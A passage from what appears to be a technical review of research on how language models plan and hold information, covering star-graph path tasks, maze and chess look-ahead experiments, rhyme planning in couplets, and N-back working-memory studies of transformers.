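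The maze experiment doesn't isolate the effect of written steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0 to 78 percent on the listed mazes when it had to reason first, but it also scored 74 percent when the explanation came after the route, and an explanation can't help a model find a route it has already given. The models may have reasoned first despite the instruction, or the longer prompt may have helped in some other way, such as making the required answer format clearer. Even with the shortest prompt, the models wrote down each square of the route and could use it to choose the next one.

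Li, Zhu and colleagues also tested whether models reuse what they have already worked out. Each model answered four questions about distances in a maze, and the fourth repeated the first. *SpatialBench*, the study's companion website, concludes that the models had "no spatial memory", but the detailed results are more mixed. Gemini and GPT-5 mini repeated the whole calculation. Claude often referred to its earlier analysis, and its accuracy was the same on both questions at every maze size. That accuracy was only 32 to 60 percent on true-or-false questions, so Claude was apparently reusing wrong answers. DeepSeek's second answer was much shorter, yet its accuracy on five-by-five mazes rose from 50 to 84 percent.

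Another test was designed so that the answers to the first two questions would help with a third. Gemini was the only model that mentioned earlier results, and it did so only sometimes. Each model's accuracy on the third question differed from its average on the first two by less than three percentage points. But the third question compared the distances from the top-right corner to the centre and to the bottom-left corner, which neither earlier question had asked for. The models had little to reuse, so the test is weak evidence that they can't reuse earlier results.

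The companies behind these models have since released newer ones, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models. The scores above are not a reliable guide to what the newer models can do.

### Do the steps have to be words?

The theory requires only that the model can feed each written result back into its lower layers and distinguish it from other results. The results don't have to be words. In Li, Liu and colleagues' proof, each written step is the value of a logic gate, and for the die, 60 arbitrary symbols would work as well as 60 names.

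Models can also write intermediate steps in code instead of ordinary language. Su and colleagues had models reason only in code or only in plain-language comments. With 30 percent of its usual tokens, Gemini 3 Flash scored 43 percent with code and 0 percent with comments. The researchers suggest that a fragment of code retains more of its meaning than a fragment of a sentence. But in the code condition, a computer ran the program to get the answer, so the comparison doesn't show that models combine steps more easily when the steps are written in code.

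A model can also skip written symbols. In a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model uses the vector it computed at one step, instead of a token, as the input to the next. They point out that a fixed number of these vector steps has the same limit as a fixed number of passes. If the number of steps can grow with the problem, vectors could serve the same purpose as written tokens. The looped transformer that followed ten facts in six loops is a small example of results passing from one round of layers to the next without any text.

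*Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in special tokens that have no meaning in any human language. The tokens look like filler to a human reader, but unlike a fixed row of dots, they can carry a result if the model's choice of tokens depends on the problem.

In spatial problems, a model could write a sketch or a list of coordinates instead of sentences. The maze results give some reason to expect lists to work better than sketches made of characters, but the researchers chose the format of those mazes and the models didn't draw anything themselves. A more direct test would have a model solve the same door problems while recording each position as a sentence, as coordinates or as a mark on a character map, with the same number of tokens for each. If accuracy differed between the formats, the form of the steps would matter in addition to the computation and storage they provide.

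## Does a model work out later steps before it commits to the first?

When a model tracks a position, each result depends only on what came before it. Planning is different because the first step depends on later ones. Someone at a junction can't tell whether to turn left or right until they know where each road leads. A language model writes its answer in order, so unless it has already written out some reasoning, it must work out the later steps in its activations before it writes the first.

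Many tasks that look like planning don't require a model to work out later steps before choosing the first. If most routes reach the goal, or the right first step usually points towards it, a model can do well with a simple rule. To test for planning, researchers need problems in which a model can find the right first step only by working out the later ones.

### One node, several arms

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a problem of this kind using a graph, which is a set of points, or nodes, joined by links. Their graph is shaped like a star, with several arms of equal length leaving a central node and the goal at the end of one arm. The model reads the links in random order, then the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them.

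Suppose a model must find a path from 7 to 88 using the links 40→3, 7→25, 61→88, 7→12, 25→61 and 12→40. The answer is 7, 25, 61, 88. The first choice is between 12 and 25, and the two links from 7 aren't enough to tell which is right. A solver could follow both paths to their ends, but working backwards is easier because only 61 leads to 88, only 25 leads to 61, and only 7 leads to 25. A model that writes the path forwards has to do this search before it writes "25".

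Language models normally learn by predicting each token from the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. When the model learns to predict 61, its input already contains 25, so it can find the link that starts at 25 and copy the other end. It can predict 88 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. The cheat works for every step except the first, the only one that requires planning.

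The researchers trained two transformers and a recurrent network called Mamba on 200,000 of these graphs, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. With up to ten arms, all three did about as well as random guessing, choosing the right arm about 49 percent of the time with two arms, 20 percent with five and 10 percent with ten.

When the researchers supplied a random first step, the larger transformer, GPT-2 Large, followed that arm to its end at least 99.7 percent of the time on these graphs, so it had learned to follow a path but not to choose one. It also did no better when trained on the first step alone, which suggests that the shortcut removes the help the later steps could have given, rather than making the first step harder to learn. Without that help, the model has to discover a whole chain of lookups at once. If each of l lookups has C possible operations, there are Cˡ combinations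 to try, and a combination with one mistake is usually no better than a guess.

Two changes to the training helped. One, called "teacherless" training, replaced the correct answer in the model's input with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. The other had the model write the path backwards from the goal. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large got completely right.

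| Arms | Nodes on the path, including the start | Guessing | Standard training | Teacherless | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0 | 99.9 |

Writing backwards works because each step is then a single lookup, so the model doesn't need to plan. Teacherless training is more interesting because the model still has to give the first step without seeing the others. On graphs with five arms, GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, which suggests it worked back from the goal. If so, it must have held the whole path in its activations before it produced the first node. Bachmann and Nagarajan inferred this from the order in which accuracy rose and did not look for the path inside the model.

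However, models trained with the teacherless method usually could not fit even the training examples, and Mamba failed on every graph. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method did not work consistently. Standard training does not always fail, since one of the GPT-2-sized models described earlier learned to write shortest paths on the kind of grid walk it had trained on. Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether standard training also fails on ordinary text, and they did not test very large models.

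### Predicting several steps of a maze

Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) tried a related change to training in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*. They hid a random share of the tokens in each example, from none to all, and had the model predict the hidden ones from the rest. During training, the model might therefore see only the end of a path and have to predict the beginning. At test time, it wrote the path one token at a time from the start, like an ordinary language model.

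Both kinds of training used 100,000 mazes and models with 8 million parameters. Each maze had only one route to the goal that didn't double back. The table shows the percentage of new mazes for which the model got the whole path right.

| Maze size | Next-token training | Multi-step training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 × 10 | 45.2 | 100 |
| 20 × 20 | 20.6 | 100 |
| 30 × 30 | 18.8 | 93.8 |

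In the ten-by-ten mazes, the model trained on next-token prediction got 46.0 percent of individual tokens right, barely more than the percentage of whole paths it got right. The wrong paths must therefore have been wrong at almost every token, as we would expect if the model often chose badly near the start.

On another kind of maze, a multi-step model with 8 million parameters solved 85.5 percent of the largest examples. In earlier research, a next-token model with 175 million parameters solved 19.3 percent, or 70.2 percent when also trained on records of a search algorithm solving the mazes.

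These results show that the training task matters, but not that the successful models worked out later steps before the first. Nolte and colleagues did not change any activations to test whether the first move depended on a representation of later ones. The models in the first table also differed in design, because the researchers gave the next-token models the design that worked better for that kind of training.

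### Learning to search

Working backward from the goal of a star graph never involves a choice, but most graphs branch in both directions. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on more varied graphs. Each model was given a list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and had to output the next node on a path to the goal. It never output the rest of the path, so it couldn't use the Clever Hans cheat.

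The training examples made a large difference. In randomly generated graphs, a model usually has to look only one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to look further. The researchers then generated graphs that required every search depth equally often and gave simple rules no advantage. A six-layer model trained on these was almost perfect on new graphs. When its training covered depths up to 12, it could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing deeper.

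To find out how the model did this, the researchers changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected its prediction. They concluded that the model searches from every node at once. At each node's position, it stores the set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges sets that overlap. The distance these sets cover can double with each layer, as it did when other small transformers combined neighbouring shuffles in pairs. This search method accounted for almost all the examples in the trained models, but the same analysis did not find it in an untrained one.

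Saparov and colleagues also trained a model on star graphs, and it performed reasonably well even on the graphs with balanced search depths. Bachmann and Nagarajan's model had failed on star graphs, but the stars in this later experiment had arms of different lengths, so the model could learn short searches before long ones. It also had 883 million training examples instead of 200,000, and attention that ran in both directions. The original failure is therefore better evidence about how a model learns than about what a transformer can compute.

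When model size was fixed, fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew. Larger models did not reliably learn the task from less training. The researchers also let models write out their search, with the nodes visited so far listed in the input. Three layers were then enough at every graph size they tried, but larger graphs were still harder to learn.

They conclude that training larger transformers in the standard way is unlikely to produce robust search, though they say much larger models might behave differently. Their models were tiny and trained only on graphs, so the experiments are better evidence about how transformers learn to search than about the limits of commercial models.

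### A graph stored as a geometry

In all these tasks, the model reads a new graph each time. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) instead had transformers memorise one very large star graph during training. Each model learned every link separately, in both directions. It also learned to write the path from the centre to the end of only some of the arms.

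The researchers then gave the model the ends of the other arms. It had learned every link in these arms but had never seen a complete path along any of them. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, models could name the first step with as much as 100 percent accuracy, even when their path training had consisted only of first steps. Some of these paths had ten links, so a model that worked back from the end would have had to chain up to ten facts internally.

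The explanation lies in how the model stores the links. The usual view is that a network keeps facts in something like a lookup table. If Φ(u) is the vector for node u, the model's score for v as a neighbour of u is

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v).

The matrix W records which nodes are linked, and the vectors can be arbitrary labels. In the geometric alternative, the vectors themselves carry the information:

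score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v).

Nodes that are close in the graph now have similar vectors, even if no training example contains both of them. As a toy example, suppose the first nodes of two arms have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the last node of the first arm has the vector (0.9, 0.1), its score is 0.9 with the first node of its own arm and 0.1 with the first node of the other. The model can choose the first step with one comparison, without going through the nodes in between.

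In the trained transformers, the vector for the end of an arm was closer to the vector for that arm's first node than to those for the first nodes of other arms. When the researchers froze the node vectors so that training couldn't arrange them, the models failed at the path task. This is good evidence that the models needed the geometry to solve the task.

The geometry also appeared in models trained only on single links, so it doesn't depend on practice at finding paths. Ease of learning doesn't explain it either, since on small graphs a lookup table could form in two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a much simpler network and traced the geometry there to training's tendency to favour the broadest patterns of connection, but they leave open why transformers learn it instead of a lookup table.

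This lets a model combine many facts before anyone asks a question. It also makes the model less precise, because nodes with similar vectors are easier to confuse, and the model may infer links that don't exist. The combining depends on training, so it can't directly help a model that reads an unfamiliar map in its prompt. The evidence so far comes only from symbolic graphs, and the poor results on chains of facts in ordinary language suggest that large models don't get the same benefit for most of what they know.

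### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers can use poetry to test whether models trained on ordinary text plan ahead. In a rhyming couplet, the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the last word of the first, so it helps to choose the rhyming word before starting the second line.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), part of the same research as the Dallas example, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets. One of the model's lines was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, a feature for words that rhyme with "it" was active from the beginning of the line. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model ended the line with "jaguar". When they suppressed only "rabbit", it ended the line with "habit". The model therefore used both the rhyme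 sound and a particular candidate word to choose the ending.

A model might choose an ending in advance without adjusting the rest of the line to fit it. Researchers call the early choice forward planning and the adjustment backward planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested Qwen-3 models for both by strengthening the features for a different rhyme once the model reached the end of a couplet's first line. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, this changed the second line's rhyme and some of the words leading up to it.

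The researchers then gave the altered words to a model without strengthening any features and let it finish the line. The model went back to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time, about as often as the best model rhymed correctly in normal use. It should have been more likely to use the new rhyme if the altered words had been leading towards it, so those words evidently did little to prepare for the new ending.

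Simpler sentences give clearer evidence of backward planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) used questions whose answers were nouns that take either "a" or "an", such as "an eye". In all 23 models studied, pushing the activations towards a noun that starts with a consonant made the model write "a" more often and "an" less often. This shows that a later word can affect an earlier one, but the model has to plan only one word ahead.

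Whether a change alters the rhyme also depends on where it is made. *What's the plan?* found that a change at the last word of the first line could alter the rhyme in every model, but a change at the line break that follows could do so in only some. A change at the last word might only alter the sound that the model looks up later to produce a rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore tests separately where a future rhyme is readable and where replacing the activation redirects the output. It found the rhyme readable at the line break in three families of models, but replacing the activation there redirected the output only in Gemma-3-27B.

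Even when future words can be read from a model's activations, they may not be readable far ahead. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), Llama and Qwen models generated random sequences, and the information in their activations about upcoming tokens dropped sharply the further ahead those tokens were, though this result is only correlational.

The Claude couplet experiments are the best evidence that a language model can plan the end of a line and that this plan can affect earlier words, since changing the planned rhyme in Sonnet 4.5 also changed an earlier word. But a planned rhyme is always a word, so these experiments can't show whether a model would also represent a planned route in words.

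### A chess move two turns ahead

Chess provides evidence of planning without words. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. They switched off the program's separate search, so the network had to choose each move in a single forward pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares like a token.

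One of their puzzles starts with White moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version did not, because these were more likely to require look-ahead.

To test whether Leela uses the later move, the researchers changed each board slightly in a way that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activation at one square from the altered board into the run on the original board. When they did this in layer 10 at the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example), the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect at any other square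 in each puzzle, apart from the first move's destination and the altered square, averaged only 0.55.

One attention head often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. The researchers blocked that connection by setting a single attention weight to zero. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Blocking all 4,095 other connections in the same head had a much smaller effect.

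Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, such as a knight's jumps. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The relevant heads seem to work out what the piece could do once it arrives, such as give checkmate.

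A probe identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent in a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is stronger evidence of look-ahead than any of the poetry studies provide, because the content is a future move, researchers have located it in the network, and removing it worsens the choice of the first move.

The evidence covers only one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several possible futures, as a solver must at a junction when it can't work backwards. They also selected unusually difficult positions. In 83 percent of the puzzles, Black's reply landed on the same square as White's first move, and the effects were weaker in the rest. According to the full title of *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned priors can also override look-ahead in a chess network, so representing a good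 continuation may not be enough for the network to choose it.

Leela is a chess transformer, not a language model. It processes the whole board at once, its attention runs in both directions, and its only vocabulary is chess moves. This makes it a useful counterexample to the verbal account, because a transformer can evidently use a later step to choose an earlier one without putting the later step into words.

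### How well do current models plan?

Large language models now solve many planning problems that they used to fail. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa et al., 2025) compares them with classical planners, which are programs designed for such problems, on 360 new tasks. A program checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, solved 245 tasks, the best classical planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini did worse when the researchers replaced all the meaningful names in the tasks, but it remained competitive.

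Scores on PlanBench, an older set of planning problems, are also high. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 percent across four kinds of task, including a disguised version of Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. GPT-5.4 did much worse by itself but scored 100 percent on three of the four as part of a system of agents that use a formal planning language.

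Blueprint-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, tests spatial ability instead. A model looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment and draws a floor plan. The score depends mainly on which rooms connect, with 0 for random answers and 1 for a perfect plan. By October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon and people both scored 0.586 on the leaderboard, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.497. The tie is only approximate because the models drew 50 apartments and people drew 12.

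None of these scores shows how a model combined its intermediate results. A model that reasons in writing can try a move, notice that it fails and go back before it gives the first step of its final plan. On a star graph, it could write the path backwards and then copy it in the right order. Either method can produce a correct plan without the model looking ahead within a forward pass. The 2026 maze tests described earlier have the same problem. In Blueprint-Bench 2, models can also keep notes from one apartment to the next, so a better score may partly reflect better notes about typical layouts.

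*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) tries to infer how a model plans from how much it writes. Gemini 3.0 Pro found nearly optimal plans in Blocksworld and in a version of the problem without familiar words, and the number of reasoning tokens it used grew linearly with the task. The paper takes this as a sign that the model works through the steps one at a time instead of reading the answer off an internal geometry. Summaries of the model's reasoning fit this, since they list which blocks have to move before others can. But a model could also find the plan early and then use a similar number of tokens to write out and check each step. Researchers would have to stop the reasoning partway, or alter a later step in the model's activations, and see whether the first move changed to tell these apart.

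## Do language models have working-memory limits like people's?

Language models do worse on a standard test of working memory as the test gets harder, and some of their mistakes resemble people's. This happens even though a transformer's attention can reach any earlier token in its input, which seems to give it less reason than a person to have a working-memory limit.

### The N-back task

In the N-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. Suppose N is 2 and the letters are k, t, r, k, r. The last r matches the r two positions earlier. The second k is not a match, because the letter two positions earlier is t, but someone who remembers the k three positions back may answer "match" by mistake. Psychologists call a repeat at the wrong distance a lure.

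Accuracy can be misleading on this task. Most of the letters usually aren't matches, so a person who always answered "no match" would often be right. Researchers therefore prefer a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of matches that the person reports, and F is the share of non-matches that they mistake for matches. The function z converts each share into a distance from 50 percent, in standard deviations of a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Someone who reports 81 percent of matches and mistakes 23 percent of non-matches for matches has a d′ of about 1.6.

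*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on the n-back task, using 50 sequences of 24 letters for each N from 1 to 3. The model's d′ fell to about 1 at N = 3. The researchers chose a d′ of 1 to mark the limit of a model's capacity, so they put the capacity at about three, much like people's. A different threshold would have given a different estimate, but performance clearly declined as N increased.

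Telling the model whether its last answer was right didn't remove the decline, and neither did asking it to reason step by step. However, the prompt told the model to give its reasoning after each answer, so the reasoning could not help with that answer, although the letters it mentioned stayed in the text for later answers.

### Did the models understand the task?

A model might do badly at 2-back because it is doing 1-back instead. Hu and Lewis (2024) tested this in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* by having models name the earlier letter before judging whether it matched the current one, as in "k and t are different". The table shows how often four of the models named the right letter.

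| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen did 1-back almost throughout, even after seeing a solved 2-back sequence. Gemma started with the right task but had drifted towards 1-back by the middle of the sequence. When Hu and Lewis replaced Gemma's earlier answers with ones that would be correct for 1-back, Gemma drifted more. They conclude that at least part of GPT-3.5's poor average came from the same kind of drift rather than from a limit on memory.

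Llama clearly understood the task, but it got worse as N grew. At 10-back it named the right letter 57 percent of the time, or 72 percent if it had first seen solved examples of every easier version. Without those examples, 72 percent of its same-or-different judgements at 10-back were correct, barely more than the 67 percent it would have got by always answering "different". Misunderstanding the task therefore explains some of the early results, but not Llama's decline.

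### Finding a letter and using it

That decline has two main explanations. On the precision account, the model fails to locate the right letter. In 2-back, the letters one and three positions back are next to the target, so some attention may fall on them instead. On the interference account, the model locates the target, but information about other recent letters interferes with the comparison. Both accounts predict mistakes on lures, so we can't tell from the model's answers alone which is right.

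In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested the two accounts inside 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence of 24 letters with four lures. At each letter, Gong compared the probabilities that the model gave to "match" and "no match", then supplied the correct answer before the next letter so that the model's own mistakes could not throw off later answers. The models' answers best fitted a different version of the task from the instructed one in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at N = 4 or above.

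The models still got worse as N grew. Their median d′ was 2.57 at N = 1, 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 4.28 to 1.15. At N = 2, the models mistook a median 79 percent of lures beside the target for matches, but only 4 percent of other non-matches.

To find the attention heads responsible for the task, Gong used activation patching on pairs of sequences that differed only in the target letter. If the precision account were right, the most important heads should attend to the wrong place when a model misses a true match. In the median model, the top five heads attended to the wrong place in only 16 percent of misses at N = 2, 7 percent at N = 3 and 8 percent at N = 4. In some of the remaining misses, the heads' output already favored the wrong answer, while in others it favored the right answer but the later layers did not preserve it.

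Qwen2.5-14B is an exception. Its top heads attended elsewhere in 68 percent of misses at N = 2 and 51 percent at N = 3, so the median is a poor guide to what the larger models do. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five may be less informative about how they find the target.

The pattern for lures was different. When models mistook a lure for a match, their top heads attended more to a neighbouring letter than to the target in 91 to 96 percent of cases. This may not support the precision account, because these heads appear to search for the current letter rather than for a position, and on a lure trial the current letter is at the neighbouring position. Attending to it does no harm if the model also takes account of how far back it is.

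The models' activations did contain that information. Gong trained a linear probe to tell matches from lures using the activations at the current letter. Given a random match and a random lure, the probe scored the match higher in a median of 100 percent of cases at N = 2 and 98 percent at N = 3. The models' own preference for answering "match" was higher for the match in only 63 and 58 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At N = 2, the probe also recognised 95 percent of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches.

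### Removing the other letters

Because a probe shows only that information is available, Gong also changed what happened inside the models. One change made attention more selective. A head turns its scores s into attention weights with the formula

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ),

where τ is normally 1 and a lower τ gives more of the weight to the highest score. With just two positions, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 73 and 27 percent when τ is 1, and about 82 and 18 percent when τ is 0.67. If attention were too spread out, lowering τ should help.

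Gong also changed the activations to test for interference. Gong found the directions that distinguish one letter from another and halved every earlier letter's component along them, except the target's. The model still had the position of every letter, but less information about which letters the non-targets were. The table shows the effects across the models for N from 2 to 4, except in the last row, which covers only N = 2 and 3.

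| Change | Median effect on d′ |
|---|---|
| Replace the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages | −0.93 |
| Sharpen attention in the top three heads | +0.03 to +0.05 |
| Remove half of the other letters' identity | +0.60 |
| Remove a random part of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's identity instead | −1.54 |

Removing the identity of the other letters improved performance in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. At N = 2 and 3, the median share of non-matches that models mistook for matches fell from 23 to 9 percent, while the share of matches they caught hardly changed. Qwen2.5-14B's score at N = 3 rose from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than its score at N = 2 without this change.

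A simplified version of Gong's mathematical model shows why this could work:

d′ = (S − B) / √(σ_D² + σ_z²).

S is how far a true match moves the decision towards "match", and B is how far lures move it the same way when there is no match. σ_D is the variation that the other letters add, and σ_z is all other noise. If S is 3 and the other three are each 1, d′ is 1.4. Halving the other letters' content halves both B and σ_D, which raises d′ to 2.2. The formula predicts that removing all of the content would help even more, but in the language models this raised d′ by a median of only 0.46, which Gong's model does not explain.

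The results favour interference, but the comparison between the two changes isn't quite fair. Sharpening a head's attention when it is already attending to a lure concentrates it further on the wrong letter. Blurring every letter except the target also makes the target easier to find, because the heads search for letters, so it could fix a problem with locating the target as well as a problem with using it. The better evidence against imprecise retrieval is that most models missed matches while attending to them, and that every model's activations distinguished lures from matches better than its answers did.

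*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed that models store several items in overlapping form and have to suppress the irrelevant ones to recall the right one. The team also improved performance by suppressing information about the items. Their method removes just one direction at the positions where the model answers, and when Gong repeated it, it raised d′ by a median of 0.11.

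Gong's main experiments used base models, which are trained only to predict text, and each answer was a single token. A check on small Qwen models trained to follow instructions found a similar decline. Neither test shows what happens when a model first writes "Two letters back was t". That would put the target next to the current letter, so the model would only have to compare them. Hu and Lewis's Llama named the letter first and did very well at 2-back and 3-back, but it was also five times the size of Gong's largest model. No one has yet shown how much of the interference remains when a large current model can write out its steps.

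### Models that train on the task

The transformer architecture alone does not make performance fall as N rises. Gong also trained small transformers on the N-back task from scratch. Models with a single attention layer and no residual stream declined from a d′ of 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. Models with two layers, a residual stream and learned position codes kept a d′ of at least 6.4 at every N. Xiong and colleagues also found that a two-layer transformer could learn to do working-memory tasks perfectly.

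A simple example shows why the second layer matters. Suppose a model represents two letters as 0 and 1, and one attention layer takes the average of the two letters being compared. Matching letters give 0 or 1, while different letters give 0.5. The averages for matches lie on both sides of the average for non-matches, so no single cut-off can separate them. A one-layer model with fixed attention weights would therefore fail. It can succeed only if the attention it gives the target depends on whether the letters match. With two layers, the first can copy the target to the current position, and the second can compare the two letters directly.

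The pretrained models in Gong's study had 6 to 48 layers, which is enough for this method. They may fail because predicting ordinary text rarely requires checking whether something appeared exactly three items ago.

Aaron Traylor and colleagues also studied transformers trained on human working-memory tasks and found that the models learned a form of gating, or controlling what enters memory and what comes out of it. Gating is one way to keep irrelevant items from interfering. But the fact that a model learns gating when trained on a task doesn't show that a general language model uses it when someone explains a new task in a prompt.

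Gong's recurrent networks can run short of storage because they have to hold their memory in a fixed set of numbers. One type, an LSTM, fell from a d′ of 8.2 to 1.8 when it had only 32 numbers, but it solved the task at every N when it had 512. The pretrained transformers had no comparable shortage.

### Old values that get in the way

Interference also appears when a value changes repeatedly. Suppose a patient's record gives blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, and someone asks for the latest reading. The earlier readings can make the last one harder to recall, an effect psychologists call proactive interference.

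Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform". The prompt repeatedly updated the word assigned to each category, with updates for different categories mixed together, and the model had to give the last word for each. Each category received 3 to 400 updates, so the longest prompts contained 18,400.

Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 4 updates to 40 reduced accuracy about as much as going from 40 to 400. The largest models stayed fairly accurate even at 400 updates, but almost all the medium-sized ones, which had started out perfect, dropped to zero. Wrong answers were mostly earlier words from the same category. With few updates, they tended to be the words just before the correct one.

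Because longer prompts are harder to search, Wang and Sun also varied the amount of interference while keeping the length constant, and accuracy still fell as interference increased. A model's resistance to interference depended on its number of parameters, not on the length of text it could accept. Telling models to ignore or forget earlier values helped only slightly, whereas people benefit from such instructions. People's recall also tends to level off after a certain amount of interference.

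These models date from 2025 or earlier. On the more recent variable-tracking benchmark, commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol handled overwritten values well, so the best models may no longer fail completely. Wang and Sun's benchmark also required more of the models, which had to report all 46 final values in a single answer.

Models may also differ from people in the direction of interference. *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compared proactive interference with its reverse, in which new information makes old information harder to recall. In all 39 models, old information interfered more with recall of new information than new information did with recall of old. People usually show the opposite pattern. Similar errors on the N-back task therefore don't mean that models and people generally forget in the same way.

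### Doing sums while reading

Tasks done at the same time also have to share working memory, so researchers can study it in people by adding a side task such as verbal shadowing. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) adapts this method by inserting sums into sentences, one symbol after each word, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". The model had to solve the sums and then answer a question about the sentence.

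Some sentences were plausible ("The bartender blended the cocktail") and others were implausible ("The cocktail blended the bartender"). Under pressure, people tend to rely on what makes sense and misread the implausible ones. The researchers tested seven models in three conditions: the sentence alone, the sentence with sums to ignore, and the sentence with sums to solve.

In most of the constructions tested, the gap between plausible and implausible sentences was wider when GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini had to solve the sums than when they could ignore them. The text was equally cluttered in both conditions, so clutter alone doesn't explain the difference. The effect was small in o3-mini and o4-mini, which stayed close to 100 percent accurate. The other four models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, generally did worse with sums present, whether or not they had to solve them.

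Emura and Sugawara also tested people. The gap was 2.5 percentage points with the sentence alone, 3.5 with sums to ignore and 6.4 with sums to solve. But only 14 of the 33 participants met the criteria for the analysis, and the researchers ran no statistical tests on such a small group.

They conclude that the sums use up limited resources in models, as they do in people. An explanation that assumes less is also possible. The models solved the sums before answering the question, and when they answered, the input still contained the whole sentence and the answers to the sums. Those extra numbers could have interfered with finding the right words, even if the models never had to process both tasks at once.

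### Memory far beyond people's

Other tests weaken the case that models have a small memory store. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave classic memory tests to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using thirty versions of the prompts. The models could repeat 50 digits in order with at least 99 percent accuracy, while people typically manage about seven.

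When the models had to reverse 15 digits, accuracy ranged from 0 percent in the smallest model to 83 percent in Llama 3.1 70B. People can typically reverse about five digits. In a test that alternates checking sums with remembering numbers, the models scored 92 to 99 percent and people about 53 percent. The models' scores were close to people's only on N-back, where at N = 3 the models scored 67 to 85 percent and people about 75 percent. The human figures are rough estimates from other research, but the difference in digit span is too large for this to matter.

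De Langis and colleagues suggest that models are weaker at controlling information than at storing it. They also tested card sorting, in which a player must work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes. All the models did worse than people, who typically get 70 to 80 percent right.

The Stroop test measures another kind of control. People see a word such as "red" in blue ink and have to name the colour of the ink while holding back the word they automatically read. *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* (Allan, 2026) reports that models such as ChatGPT do badly on it. A model could store both the word and the colour and still fail, so the test is better evidence about control than about capacity.

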